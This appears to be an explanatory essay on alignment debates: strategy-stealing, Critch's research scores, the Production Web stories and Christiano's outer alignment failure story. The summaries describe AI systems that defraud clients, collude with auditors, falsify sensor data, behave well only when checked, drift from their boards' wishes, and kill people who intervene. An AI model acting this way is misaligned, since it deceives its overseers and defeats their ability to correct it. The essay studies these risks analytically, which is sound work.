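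Dai thought some countries might anticipate this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader. They could then outcompete countries that refused to do the same. Every AI in this scenario is intent-aligned. A democracy could copy the strategy only by giving up the division of power it was trying to protect.

Christiano believed that people had reasonable ways to coordinate without sharing values. They could divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly and argue later about how to use them, or let members vote to forbid certain uses. They could also hold a lottery in which, for example, 99 groups pool their influence and one wins all of it. The winner then acts with a single set of values, and no group's expected share has changed. He noted that many of these arrangements work much better among people who have similar preferences or trust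 each other to behave decently. A group that expects the winner to oppress it won't enter the lottery, and rival states are the most likely to expect that.

### Keeping a share and ending up well

The strategy-stealing argument is about how influence is divided. The two hauliers fit it perfectly, since each can copy anything the other does and keeps half of their combined profit, even as their price war halves that profit. If the strategy worth copying is to buy more weapons, a hundred groups that copy it will have an arms race, and each will still have 1% of the influence.

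The expected human share can also be high even when the result is very unequal. Suppose the 100 players in Taylor's game fight until one of them owns everything, and each has the same chance of winning. The expected human share is still 99%, but almost every human group ends up with nothing.

Christiano expected groups with diverse preferences to avoid this kind of waste and "eventually approach efficient outcomes", because otherwise they could make some change that they all preferred. He added that this wasn't obvious, especially given bargaining failures. Dai replied that Christiano's claim amounted to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard. Dai was right about how much depends on this claim, as the hauliers' price war shows.

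Rohin Shah's summary, in another comment, included the missing condition that people not be "infighting amongst each other". If they also had solved alignment and held 99% of resources to begin with, he thought they would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how they would reach that position, since he usually worried about worlds where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway.

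Dai also asked Christiano what the assumption covered. Christiano had explained that he wanted to be able to argue that, "under a strategy-stealing assumption", some AI design would lead to an OK outcome. Dai pointed out that this argument needs a stronger assumption than the one the post defines, because keeping influence leads to an OK outcome only if influence is enough, which depends on the universe and our values. He suggested using separate terms for the two assumptions. Christiano didn't reply to that comment.

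So the post supports a conditional version of the default claim. If people start with most of the resources, have aligned AI as capable as any rival's, avoid ruinous conflict and use their influence well, the outcome will probably be good. Christiano argues that people with aligned AI can keep their influence. He hopes that they will later work out what they want, and he offers one hedged sentence on why they would stop wasting resources on each other. His low estimates for most of the failures suggest he was fairly optimistic about the conditions, but he had no settled view on threats.

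He wrote in his conclusion that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but is close enough to true that people could assume it and then study the exceptions. He wanted it mainly as a modest target for alignment research, which is to make AI that doesn't put its users at a disadvantage. He also observed that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This would require the 99 groups to act together, which nothing in Taylor's proof does.

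## Critch's 2020 argument that alignment work does little for existential safety

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the dangers from interactions among many people and many AI systems deserved far more attention. By the end of 2020 he had concluded that most technical work on alignment did little to prevent human extinction.

He had spent two years on ARCHES, the report that introduced the terms for one or many operators. In it, Critch and Krueger explain how each of 29 technical research directions might help prevent extinction and how it might backfire, without ranking them. Their central concept is *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and nobody could stop or reverse the change even if everyone agreed to try. It doesn't need to be smarter than people at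 everything. For example, a system that copied itself and used up resources faster than people could respond would be prepotent.

They expected prepotent AI to be deadly unless people took great care, because humans can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and food supplies. They called a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity couldn't survive its deployment, and they counted any collection of automated decision-makers as an "AI system", even if the members compete. A thousand loyal systems that together made the air unbreathable would therefore be one misaligned system. Alignment in this sense prevents extinction almost by definition. Five months later Critch used "alignment" much more narrowly, so it's easy to misread either work by assuming it uses the other's definition.

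ARCHES also contains a *multiplicity thesis*, the claim that if one person has one powerful AI system, more people and more systems will soon be involved. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own.

Critch and Krueger describe two views of what happens next. Optimists expect people to coordinate by non-technical means, as they did when they banned ozone-depleting chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Pessimists point to the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which competing trading algorithms interacted in ways their owners hadn't planned. The optimistic view is close to the default claim, but they don't name anyone who holds it. They don't predict which view will prove right, but they recommend preparing for the pessimistic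 one.

### Three claims of different strength

Critch (2020) was much less cautious in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which he wrote with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgement. He makes three claims in the post that are easy to confuse with one another.

Critch treated alignment and existential safety as different goals. He used "alignment" to cover AI succeeding at what people want as well as trying to do it, and "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He compared the two to knives and forks, which are both useful at dinner but not interchangeable. Christiano commented that he strongly agreed with the benefits of having separate terms.

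Critch also claimed that progress in alignment is "inadequate for ensuring existential safety", because alignment work usually concerns one person and one AI system. He said this worry was about half his reason for writing. He accepted that such work is a good first step, and that many people, including him, treat it as one. But he thought alignment researchers were repeating an earlier mistake, when researchers treated AI capabilities as the first step and left safety for later. His claim is only that progress in alignment doesn't ensure safety, so it contradicts only the guarantee claim and could be true even if solving alignment removed nine-tenths of the risk.

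Critch's boldest claim is that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety". This doesn't follow from the claim that alignment is inadequate, since a seat belt can't guarantee that a driver survives a crash but still helps. If Critch's claim is true and some work on coordination does help, the priority claim is false.

Critch considered two ways alignment might help. People could use it as a metaphor for aligning AI's global effects with human survival, but he thought the metaphor hid the difficulty of interactions among many agents. They could also use aligned AI to govern dangerous technology directly, which he thought amounted to taking over the world to make it safer.

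Christiano replied that this left out the standard argument for alignment work, which is that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. He called this "a direct path for impact". He also opposed taking over the world, but pointed out that aligned AI could help people negotiate or draft agreements without doing that. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Christiano on AXRP, similarly wrote that anyone who accepts the usual arguments that powerful AI is hard to align should consider alignment solutions "necessary, but not sufficient" for existential safety. They were right that Critch's list was incomplete, so his claim depends on a further argument about when firms release their systems.

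### The scores

Critch scored ten existing research areas on how much further contributions would help existential safety, taking into account who was likely to use the results. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 1 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Keep systems reliable when their surroundings change | 1 |
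| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train AI agents that interact with one another | 2 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from causing unintended harm | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions | 7 |
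| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 |

Critch's table doesn't include intent alignment. He considered it an interesting research "direction", but found too little public technical writing on it to assess it as an area. The score of 1 for preference learning is therefore not a score for intent alignment, although he extended the reasoning behind that score to alignment research "in its current technical formulations".

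Critch's scores don't simply rise with the number of parties involved. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a 2 because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of machines that might endanger people. He gave interpretability an 8, even though he classed it as work on one person and one system. If interpretability counts as alignment research, he rated part of alignment very highly.

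Critch based his high scores on a theory of how technical research can influence governments. Suppose people want a law requiring AI systems to be fair. Companies can dismiss the law as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is harder if the methods are one year away or already exist. Critch thought the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety was to anticipate such demands and show that companies could meet them. Interpretability might also let rival states understand one another's AI systems well enough to sign treaties about them.

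Rohin Shah accepted this theory and used it to argue against the low scores. In his view, governments will typically demand that a system have a hard-to-define property, such as honesty about being a machine. Developers must then train the system to have that property, using methods very close to preference learning, and use robustness research to check that the property holds outside the laboratory. So two areas that Critch scored at 1 would supply the tools for meeting the demands he wanted researchers to anticipate.

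Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of new research was the obstacle. Regulators already make such companies document how they develop their products, and can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without technical innovation. This weakens the case for the two scores of 8, at least for oversight that consists mainly of paperwork and audits.

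### Earlier release or safer release

Critch argued that alignment work might not make the world safer even if it succeeds, because progress in alignment "hastens the pace" at which companies deploy powerful systems, leaving society less time to establish treaties on AI.

Critch had applied similar reasoning to robustness research, and Christiano questioned the assumption behind it. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Better research would then help them reach that level sooner but not exceed it. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough. If research then makes reliability easier to achieve, the company will release a more reliable and somewhat slower system.

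Suppose a system starts with a reliability of 50 and a speed of 40, and each normally rises by 5 points a year. More alignment research would make reliability rise by 10 points a year instead. In Critch's model the company releases the system when its reliability reaches 80, and in Christiano's it does so when reliability and speed add up to 150.

| Release rule | Alignment research | Years until release | Reliability | Speed |
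|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 80 | Normal | 6 | 80 | 70 |
| Reliability reaches 80 | More | 3 | 80 | 55 |
| Sum reaches 150 | Normal | 6 | 80 | 70 |
| Sum reaches 150 | More | 4 | 90 | 60 |

The extra research leads to earlier release under both rules, but it makes the system more reliable only under Christiano's. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% for a system with a reliability of 80 and 5% for one with a reliability of 90, and each year of lost preparation adds one percentage point. The extra research then raises the risk from 10% to 13% under Critch's rule and lowers it to 7% under Christiano's.

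The value of lost time matters as much as the release rule. If each lost year added three points of risk instead of one, the risk in Christiano's model would be 11%, so the extra research would do slight harm there too. The research breaks even at 2.5 points a year.

Critch confirmed that the fixed level was "more or less" his assumption. He believed that reliability so dominates decisions about deploying real-world technology that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano, who proposed the alternative, offered cases or data as support. But Critch's claim depends on the stricter assumption, because even a modest willingness to trade speed for reliability would give alignment research some benefit to weigh against the lost time.

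The fixed level could also change. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested that better alignment methods might strengthen demands that companies not sell products that do things "literally no one wants". In the example, regulators who saw that a reliability of 90 was achievable might insist on it. With the extra research, the company would then release its system after four years with a reliability of 90, as in Christiano's model. Critch himself says that research helps governance in this way, and he doesn't explain why alignment research should be an exception.

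Nisan also doubted that the level of alignment companies chose would be high enough. A product might pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but still be misaligned enough to end the world. If that is right and the level stays fixed, alignment research alone won't help, and somebody also has to raise the level.

The argument about speed also applies to interpretability. Critch expected it to become a crucial bottleneck in product development for many companies, so progress on it should bring release forward too. Early release therefore can't explain the gap between 8 and 1 by itself. His belief that outsiders can use interpretability to hold companies to account must explain the rest. He said he might become less enthusiastic if interpretability work became mainly commercial or military.

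His low score for robustness is also in some tension with his own argument. Critch calculated that if people and AI systems perform a risky operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe to give even a 55% chance that none goes wrong. He then asked how anyone could know that something that had been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting would stay safe a million times in changing conditions. Christiano replied that answering this was basically the goal of robustness research. Critch valued the field for what it teaches researchers, but thought contributing to it had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate.

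### Society after alignment

Critch also described the "alignment revolution" he expected if alignment succeeded. In this scenario, companies sell AI systems that people can align with themselves, and these spread widely. Society becomes too complicated and fast for people to monitor, so they need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable. He doubted that existing laws could keep such an economy stable. He thought it "a terrible idea" to leave these questions to future AI, because people would become less able to tell whether its answers were reasonable.

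Christiano was less worried about how society would get from one aligned system to many. He thought that firms and governments, as well as individuals, could use alignment methods, and that AI systems representing people's interests could take part in markets and democracies. But he agreed completely that many important problems would remain "even if we can align AI", and he wanted to know which of the biggest remaining risks technical research could address.

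He then named two things he thought worth doing. The first was to improve institutions before AI puts them under strain. He ranked this among the most important ways to make the world better, though he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. The second was to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, which he considered one of the most important kinds of research "other than alignment". This suggests he didn't believe alignment was enough.

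Sammy Martin, another commenter, asked why anyone would put all their hopes on "plan A", meaning alignment, when plan B was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't taking a strong stand for doing so, and was trying to understand why Critch considered plan B much more important even before taking neglect into account. So Christiano didn't hold the position Martin was questioning, at least in this exchange. His two routes are reasons for optimism about a world with aligned AI, but he didn't say that such a world would probably turn out well.

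Critch answered some months later, after publishing a follow-up post with stories of such failures, including one about a "Production Web" of automated companies. He argued that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might bring disaster sooner. In his view, AI systems should fit into society, so other people must be able to see that the systems are beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing. Being able to see this would have helped in the case of the hauliers' negotiators, because an owner who could verify that a rival's system would pay for proper brakes would have less reason to cut his own spending.

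Critch also told Christiano that he put the "plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. A plurality may be less than half, so this is compatible with the risk-share claim. But he told Vanessa Kosoy that the processes in his follow-up post made up the majority of his probability of human extinction from advanced AI. If aligning individual systems wouldn't stop those processes, the risk-share claim is false on the extinction standard.

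Two other commenters came closer than Christiano to the default claim. Shah had estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if people focused on the long-term future did nothing to prevent them. He was "a lot more optimistic" than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with AI risk, though he may still have been quite worried. William_S suggested that AI aligned with what people would want on reflection could help solve many of the other problems, but that people would still want to work on those problems themselves, partly because AI might become dangerous before it could help and partly so that they could check its solutions.

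### Kosoy's three outcomes

Kosoy restated the dispute in terms of three kinds of progress: making AI more capable, aligning one system with one user ("atomic" alignment), and aligning all AI systems collectively with society ("social" alignment). She described what happens if either kind of alignment falls behind capability.

- In outcome A, atomic alignment falls behind. Powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value to people.
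- In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. AI serves a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it. Factions may also go to war.
- In outcome C, both keep up, and AI serves society as a whole.

Kosoy thought C was arguably better than B and B better than A, though she could imagine versions of B that were worse than A. But researchers can't decide what to work on from that ranking alone. They should work on social alignment if atomic alignment will be solved in time anyway, but on atomic alignment if it is hard and solving it would make social alignment easy. The choice also depends on whether progress on one depends on the other, and on how bad B would be for everyone outside the elite. Kosoy took Critch to be saying that social alignment should be the main focus. She was "less convinced" of this and asked for more detailed arguments,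 but she didn't claim that he was wrong.

Christiano had trouble seeing how failures of social alignment would lead to outcome B. He asked why firms and governments wouldn't be able to use AI to represent their shareholders and constituents. He also asked why a group that gained far more power than everyone else would adopt the techniques researchers had invented for sharing control.

Kosoy replied that the answer depended on how AI's capability grows with investment. If one project gets far ahead, whoever controls it has all the power, so the system must either be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If ordinary people can afford useful AI, she still expected companies and governments to use their greater capital to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant. She thought only regulation could prevent this, and compared it to the state's monopoly on violence.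 In the intermediate case, a limited number of powerful AI systems would need to be good at coordinating, which capable systems might or might not manage automatically.

Christiano also suspected that Critch was more concerned about failures in which "no one gets what they want". He seems to have been right, since Critch directed Kosoy to his follow-up post on extinction. The outcomes Kosoy describes differ mostly in whom AI serves, and in her version of B an elite wins. In the hauliers' price war, none of the people the AI serves win. A similar conflict that killed everyone would fall under B only because she briefly mentions war between factions.

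### Did people confuse the terms?

Critch wrote that a number of blogs "seem to treat" AI safety, alignment and existential safety as near-synonyms. He named LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of this debate, but did not quote any posts or name any authors.

He also suggested an innocent explanation. Some people use "alignment" for the broader goal of making AI technology serve human values, and he thought the Alignment Forum might have been named in that spirit. People who use the word that way can treat it as a near-synonym for existential safety without believing that loyal AI systems are enough. The older Arbital definition, which Dai had quoted to Christiano in 2018, is better evidence of this broad usage.

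The replies to Critch on the Alignment Forum give little evidence that its members thought intent alignment was enough. Christiano welcomed the separate terms, Filan called alignment insufficient, and Nisan wanted special effort on problems with several stakeholders as well as on alignment. Nobody in the thread argued that intent alignment guarantees good collective outcomes. The commenters had chosen to respond to a post on this distinction, so they may have been more careful than the average reader. They disputed Critch's much stronger claim that alignment work generally doesn't help. Christiano thought the main thing that would change his mind was an argument about the relative size of the risks.

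## The 2021 dispute over the Production Web stories

Critch's 2020 post warned about interactions among many AI systems but included no story of how people would die. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Two are about automated war, and the rest are versions of what he called the Production Web.

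The Production Web begins with software that can understand language and plan well enough to recommend business decisions. Competing technology companies sell it as a "management assistant". Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including some people management. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms form the production web, which can keep running without outside help. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous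 retirement packages.

People get huge quantities of cheap goods. But the companies stop using banks, because payments run by humans are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Legal cases are hard to bring, since competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be better off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong objectives, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

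### Why the order of automation doesn't matter

Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ended the same way. He uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, for a social process that reaches the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. He thought the same might be true of AI, where aligning or shutting down one company's system may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

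The order in which firms automate the work makes no difference. Suppose a building project needs 10 days of management, 10 of engineering and 5 of banking, and software can do each job in a day. A firm that automates management first cuts the total from 25 days to 16, then to 7 and then to 3. A firm that starts with banking goes from 25 to 21, then 12, then 3. At every stage the remaining human work causes most of the delay, so a competitor can always gain by automating it. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop because it keeps pushing firms toward faster production whatever they have automated so far.

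In another version, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence, and by the end no government can stop the companies without a civil war. In a version that takes little more than a year, software organisations trade without human managers and win people over with free houses. Three of the organisations agree to divide the planet among themselves and cover it with factories.

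All these versions assume that somebody will always make the most efficient change and that regulators will eventually fall behind. One commenter who greatly admired the post doubted the first assumption, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. Critch's retellings change who automates what, but automated production always destroys the things people need, so comparing them can't test that last step. Competition may well explain why firms automate everything, but it doesn't yet explain why they would then kill their owners.

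Critch wrote that one could blame the disaster on many agents who each played a part, or on the competitive pressure that squeezed people out. The obvious remedy is to give every agent a strong preference for human survival in the first case, and to reduce the pressure in the second. He considered both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", and didn't present RAAPs as a reason to give up on alignment.

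### Where do the profits go?

Christiano asked in the comments why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate everything, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as possible, but to make its owners better off. He couldn't see when it would start using its resources against their interests.

He compared the Production Web to people trading today. Those who produce more gain more influence, so people make a lot, but mostly to get what they want. Competition can force firms to produce and reinvest a lot without determining what anyone eventually does with the proceeds.

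The ending puzzled him for the same reason. The machines in the story still manage to get electricity and build factories. If they were loyal, he would expect them to put as much effort into supplying food and oxygen when their owners were running out. He also asked why a loyal chief executive that foresaw a disaster wouldn't explain it to the board. Kosoy likewise thought the systems in the story were simply misaligned with their users.

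The story's wording supports them. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that their developers tuned to produce good business practices. When Christiano said this sounded like a description of misaligned firms, Critch answered that he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to say "misaligned". So the original story isn't a counterexample to the guarantee claim, which is only about worlds where every system is intent-aligned.

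Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. A firm might raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives. Someone who owns shares in two rivals can lose money when one destroys the other. An AI that maximised the share price could therefore harm the people who own the shares. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whether we treat the company or its owners as the operator. Critch and Krueger had left this question open when they counted some institutions as single stakeholders.

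### The board that stops checking in

Critch responded with a more specific case. A company has an automated chief executive that is highly but imperfectly aligned with its board. At first they meet regularly, and the board's corrections keep the AI's decisions closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

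Every other board is doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop. The boards have the same problem with supervision that the hauliers had with brakes. Neither the boards nor their AI systems reach a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He said that by the end of the story the machines have managed to bargain over simple goals such as production, but not over complicated ones such as protecting human values.

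Critch saw the disaster as a bargaining failure. Each board accepted a loss of control that it would have refused if the others had refused too, and the way to prevent the disaster is an agreement among them. He said he had thought this reading was obvious and regretted not writing "bargaining failure" in more places.

Christiano thought the chief executive was clearly misaligned. He considered a "paradigm example" of the problem to be an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or one that behaves well only when someone can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. He said the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners, "but they don't care". He agreed that an aligned system wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

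The two men describe the same case differently because Critch didn't specify what the AI would do if the board changed its mind. Suppose the board skips ten meetings and then asks for the shareholders' money. If the AI refuses, it is misaligned, and competition merely gave it the opportunity to act that way. If it pays, the shareholders can buy food and clean water, so their deaths in the story would need another cause.

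Oxygen would be a better example for Critch's argument than farmland. Although a loyal AI can buy its owners a farm, it can't keep the air breathable while a thousand other firms use up the oxygen. Stopping its own firm would cost the owners money and save almost no oxygen. Even if the AI told the board everything and obeyed every order, the owners would still need an agreement with everyone else. Critch and Christiano could both call that a bargaining failure. But Christiano's question about the chief executive would remain, because every firm's loyal AI would be warning its owners that they would soon suffocate.

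### Alignment by degree

Critch thought part of the dispute was about language. He said Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no property, while he himself used it for a matter of degree, or for the process of making a system more aligned. He expected researchers to improve alignment without ever making it perfect, and he thought it unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. Even tiny failure rates add up, as in his 2020 post's example of an operation repeated a million times.

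This warning is fair for decisions that must all go right, but it is too pessimistic about decisions that people can reverse. For example, an aligned system that buys the wrong fruit can go back to the shop.

Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, though he thought it was too messy to capture in a single number. But he considered the systems in the story very misaligned, and thought the story was risky "precisely to the extent" that they were misaligned.

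A commenter made a stronger case for Critch's position with an example in which two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If the only stable outcome is a ruthless contest for resources, the systems could make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 such systems and human welfare starts at 10. Grabbing resources from the others adds 1 to a system's own holdings and lowers human welfare by 0.1. With a weight of 0.1 on its holdings and 0.9 on human welfare, the gain counts for 0.10 and the harm for 0.09, so the system grabs the resources. The other 99 do the same, their gains cancel out, and human welfare falls to zero.

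If each system gave human values 92% of the weight, the gain would count for 0.080 and the harm for 0.092, so none of them would grab. An enforceable agreement would also prevent the disaster. But with 1,000 systems each doing a tenth as much harm, the weight on human values would have to be above 99%. Better alignment helps, as Christiano would expect, but the amount needed depends on the number of competitors, which fits Critch's doubt that anyone could define sufficient alignment without referring to the social setting.

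Another commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch had different check-ins in mind. If a small team can correct the AI chief executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If the correction takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description is more accurate. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

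### Which problem will companies solve anyway?

Critch used the story of the board to argue against the priority claim. He thought the next thoughtful researcher should work on bargaining and cooperation, because companies already have good reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to do this.

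Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story do try but fail. He thought a few people could make a large difference because so few were working on alignment at the time. He also thought early work was valuable because a field takes time to grow, and AI might improve too quickly for researchers to solve the problems at the last minute.

His best argument drew on the story, in which the board is reasonably happy with its AI chief executive, which appears to do a good job and passes the audits that people can understand. He argued that if customers are content with systems like that, commercial incentives may not produce alignment good enough to keep them alive.

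Critch replied that he wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. But he thought that if "another Paul" came along, that person would do more good by studying how many people and many systems interact, because those interactions affect what people want their AI to do.

### What it costs to keep human values

Critch also worried that organisations that only aim to acquire more resources would tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought the first group would win only "very, very slowly". In his example, if the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world falls "by about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

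The exact answer depends on how saving leads to growth. If growth is proportional to saving, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, which leaves 69% of the original share. If savings instead double each period, the economy grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per period and the person's wealth by 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. After about 13.5 periods, the economy is 10,000 times larger and the person still has 57% of the original share. Christiano's "about half" was a reasonable approximation and, if anything, slightly overstated the loss.

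The table adds two less favourable cases.

| Own saving | Average saving | How wealth grows | Own wealth grows by a factor of | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | In proportion to saving | 6,900 | 69% |
| 95% | 99% | Saved wealth doubles each period | 5,700 | 57% |
| 95% | 99% | Saved wealth grows 10% each period | 120 | 1% |
| 25% | 100% | In proportion to saving | 10 | 0.1% |

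In Christiano's example, someone spends five times as large a fraction as everyone else and still keeps more than half of their share. He thought people could be safe and increasingly comfortable on a small fraction of what they started with, so keeping human values needn't even take that much. He also said that taxes usually transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. He considered the pressures Critch described "too weak to do anything before the end of time" unless alignment itself turned out to be hard.

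The last two rows show that spending too much or saving too little could change that conclusion. Someone who spends 5% of their wealth each period will lose nearly all of their share if wealth grows slowly. Christiano put the global savings rate at only 25%, and people who saved at that rate while power-seekers saved everything would become ten times richer but keep only a thousandth of their share. His calculation shows that people could keep both their values and most of their influence, but not that they would save enough to do so.

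It also assumes that property is secure. Christiano himself thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space, and that losses from war would be far larger than any gradual loss from spending. A savings rate also doesn't measure damage to the air. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he thought ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on, while several powers were still racing.

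### A subculture that wants only power

Christiano asked what that advantage was. Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture begins to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture, but it makes A more productive, and A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow to keep up. People who don't care whether humanity survives gradually gain power, until they lose control of their own existence too.

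This is a better test of intent alignment than the original Production Web because Critch specified that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members. The AI systems do what their operators want, and the danger comes from which operators gain power.

But Christiano still didn't see why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing could also invest their money to have more influence later. Critch answered that their easiest way to do so would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. As more organisations came to resemble it, their shared interest in power would help them coordinate, a worry Dai had already raised about groups with unified values. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he wanted to know why it was ahead in the first place.

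He also doubted that businesses would cooperate in this way. If the United States and China both make widgets, Critch's argument seems to require that their widget industries cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. But competition would favour an American firm that sold its methods to Chinese rivals over one that gave them away. He asked for a concrete example of cooperation that would let the industries overwhelm the cultures they came from.

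Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. He thought the parts of a company that bargained best would be fast, simple and less concerned with human survival, and would gradually take over the company. This doesn't explain why a bargain that helps two companies should favour the parts of them that care least about people. The three organisations that divide the planet in his fast story cooperate successfully, but only because he wrote the story that way. Christiano had the stronger argument in this exchange. Critch ended it by saying he planned to write another post about the main confusions.

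### Christiano's version of the disaster

Christiano had written a similar story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems run factories, investments and armies so complicated that people can judge them only by results. "Outer" refers to the objective that developers set in training. The systems pursue that objective, roughly that people should be pleased with the results in hindsight, but it isn't what people really want.

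Early warnings include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt a city's communications to make everything look fine, then let the enemy take the city. Developers respond by penalising any fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. This works for a while, and most people are healthier and happier than before.

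But machines eventually build and run the sensors too, and people can no longer tell whether a lack of reported problems means there are none. The machines then disable the sensors, replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

| | Production Web | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems pursue | Roughly, production in their own industry | Results that people will judge to be good |
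| Why people don't stop them | Companies and countries that hold back fall behind | A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant |
| How people lose | Companies use up land, water and oxygen | Machines seize the sensors and remove anyone who interferes |
| What its author emphasises | Competition and failed bargaining | The misalignment of every machine |

Competition matters in both stories. Christiano told Critch that people in his own story could have avoided the disaster by making deals in advance, having a competent world government, or learning to build aligned systems. But he insisted that every machine in the story was misaligned, because none of them cared whether people got what they wanted. He didn't think the machines were trying to help people but failing because of how they interacted.

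Critch suspected that many people had a confused expectation that alignment solutions would be enough, on the technological side, to prevent existential risk from AI. Christiano said this wasn't his view of intent alignment, and that AI progress created or worsened many existential risks beyond intent alignment. He did think intent alignment was "sufficient to avoid" the problem in the Production Web story, but that claim covers only one scenario and doesn't imply that intent alignment guarantees a good outcome in general, or even makes one likely.

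### Two failures in one story

Shah summarised both stories for his newsletter and thought they were quite similar, although Critch had emphasised a failure of coordination and Christiano a failure of intent alignment. He thought the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed.

That agreement commits him to a higher view of alignment work than his 2020 post suggests. If removing the alignment failure is enough to make the Production Web implausible, alignment work could improve existential safety considerably, at least against this danger. He could still argue that companies will do most of that work anyway, or that one more researcher would achieve more on coordination. But those arguments concern the priority claim and don't show that alignment itself is unhelpful.

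Critch told Christiano that he did not believe "cooperation is all you need" or "alignment is all you need". He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and said people would need to be good at both cooperation and alignment to solve it. He also accepted that, for any given release date, better alignment technology would be good and would complement better cooperation technology. Christiano thought they were "on broadly the same page". They did not settle their older disagreement about whether alignment research makes released systems safer or only brings the release forward.

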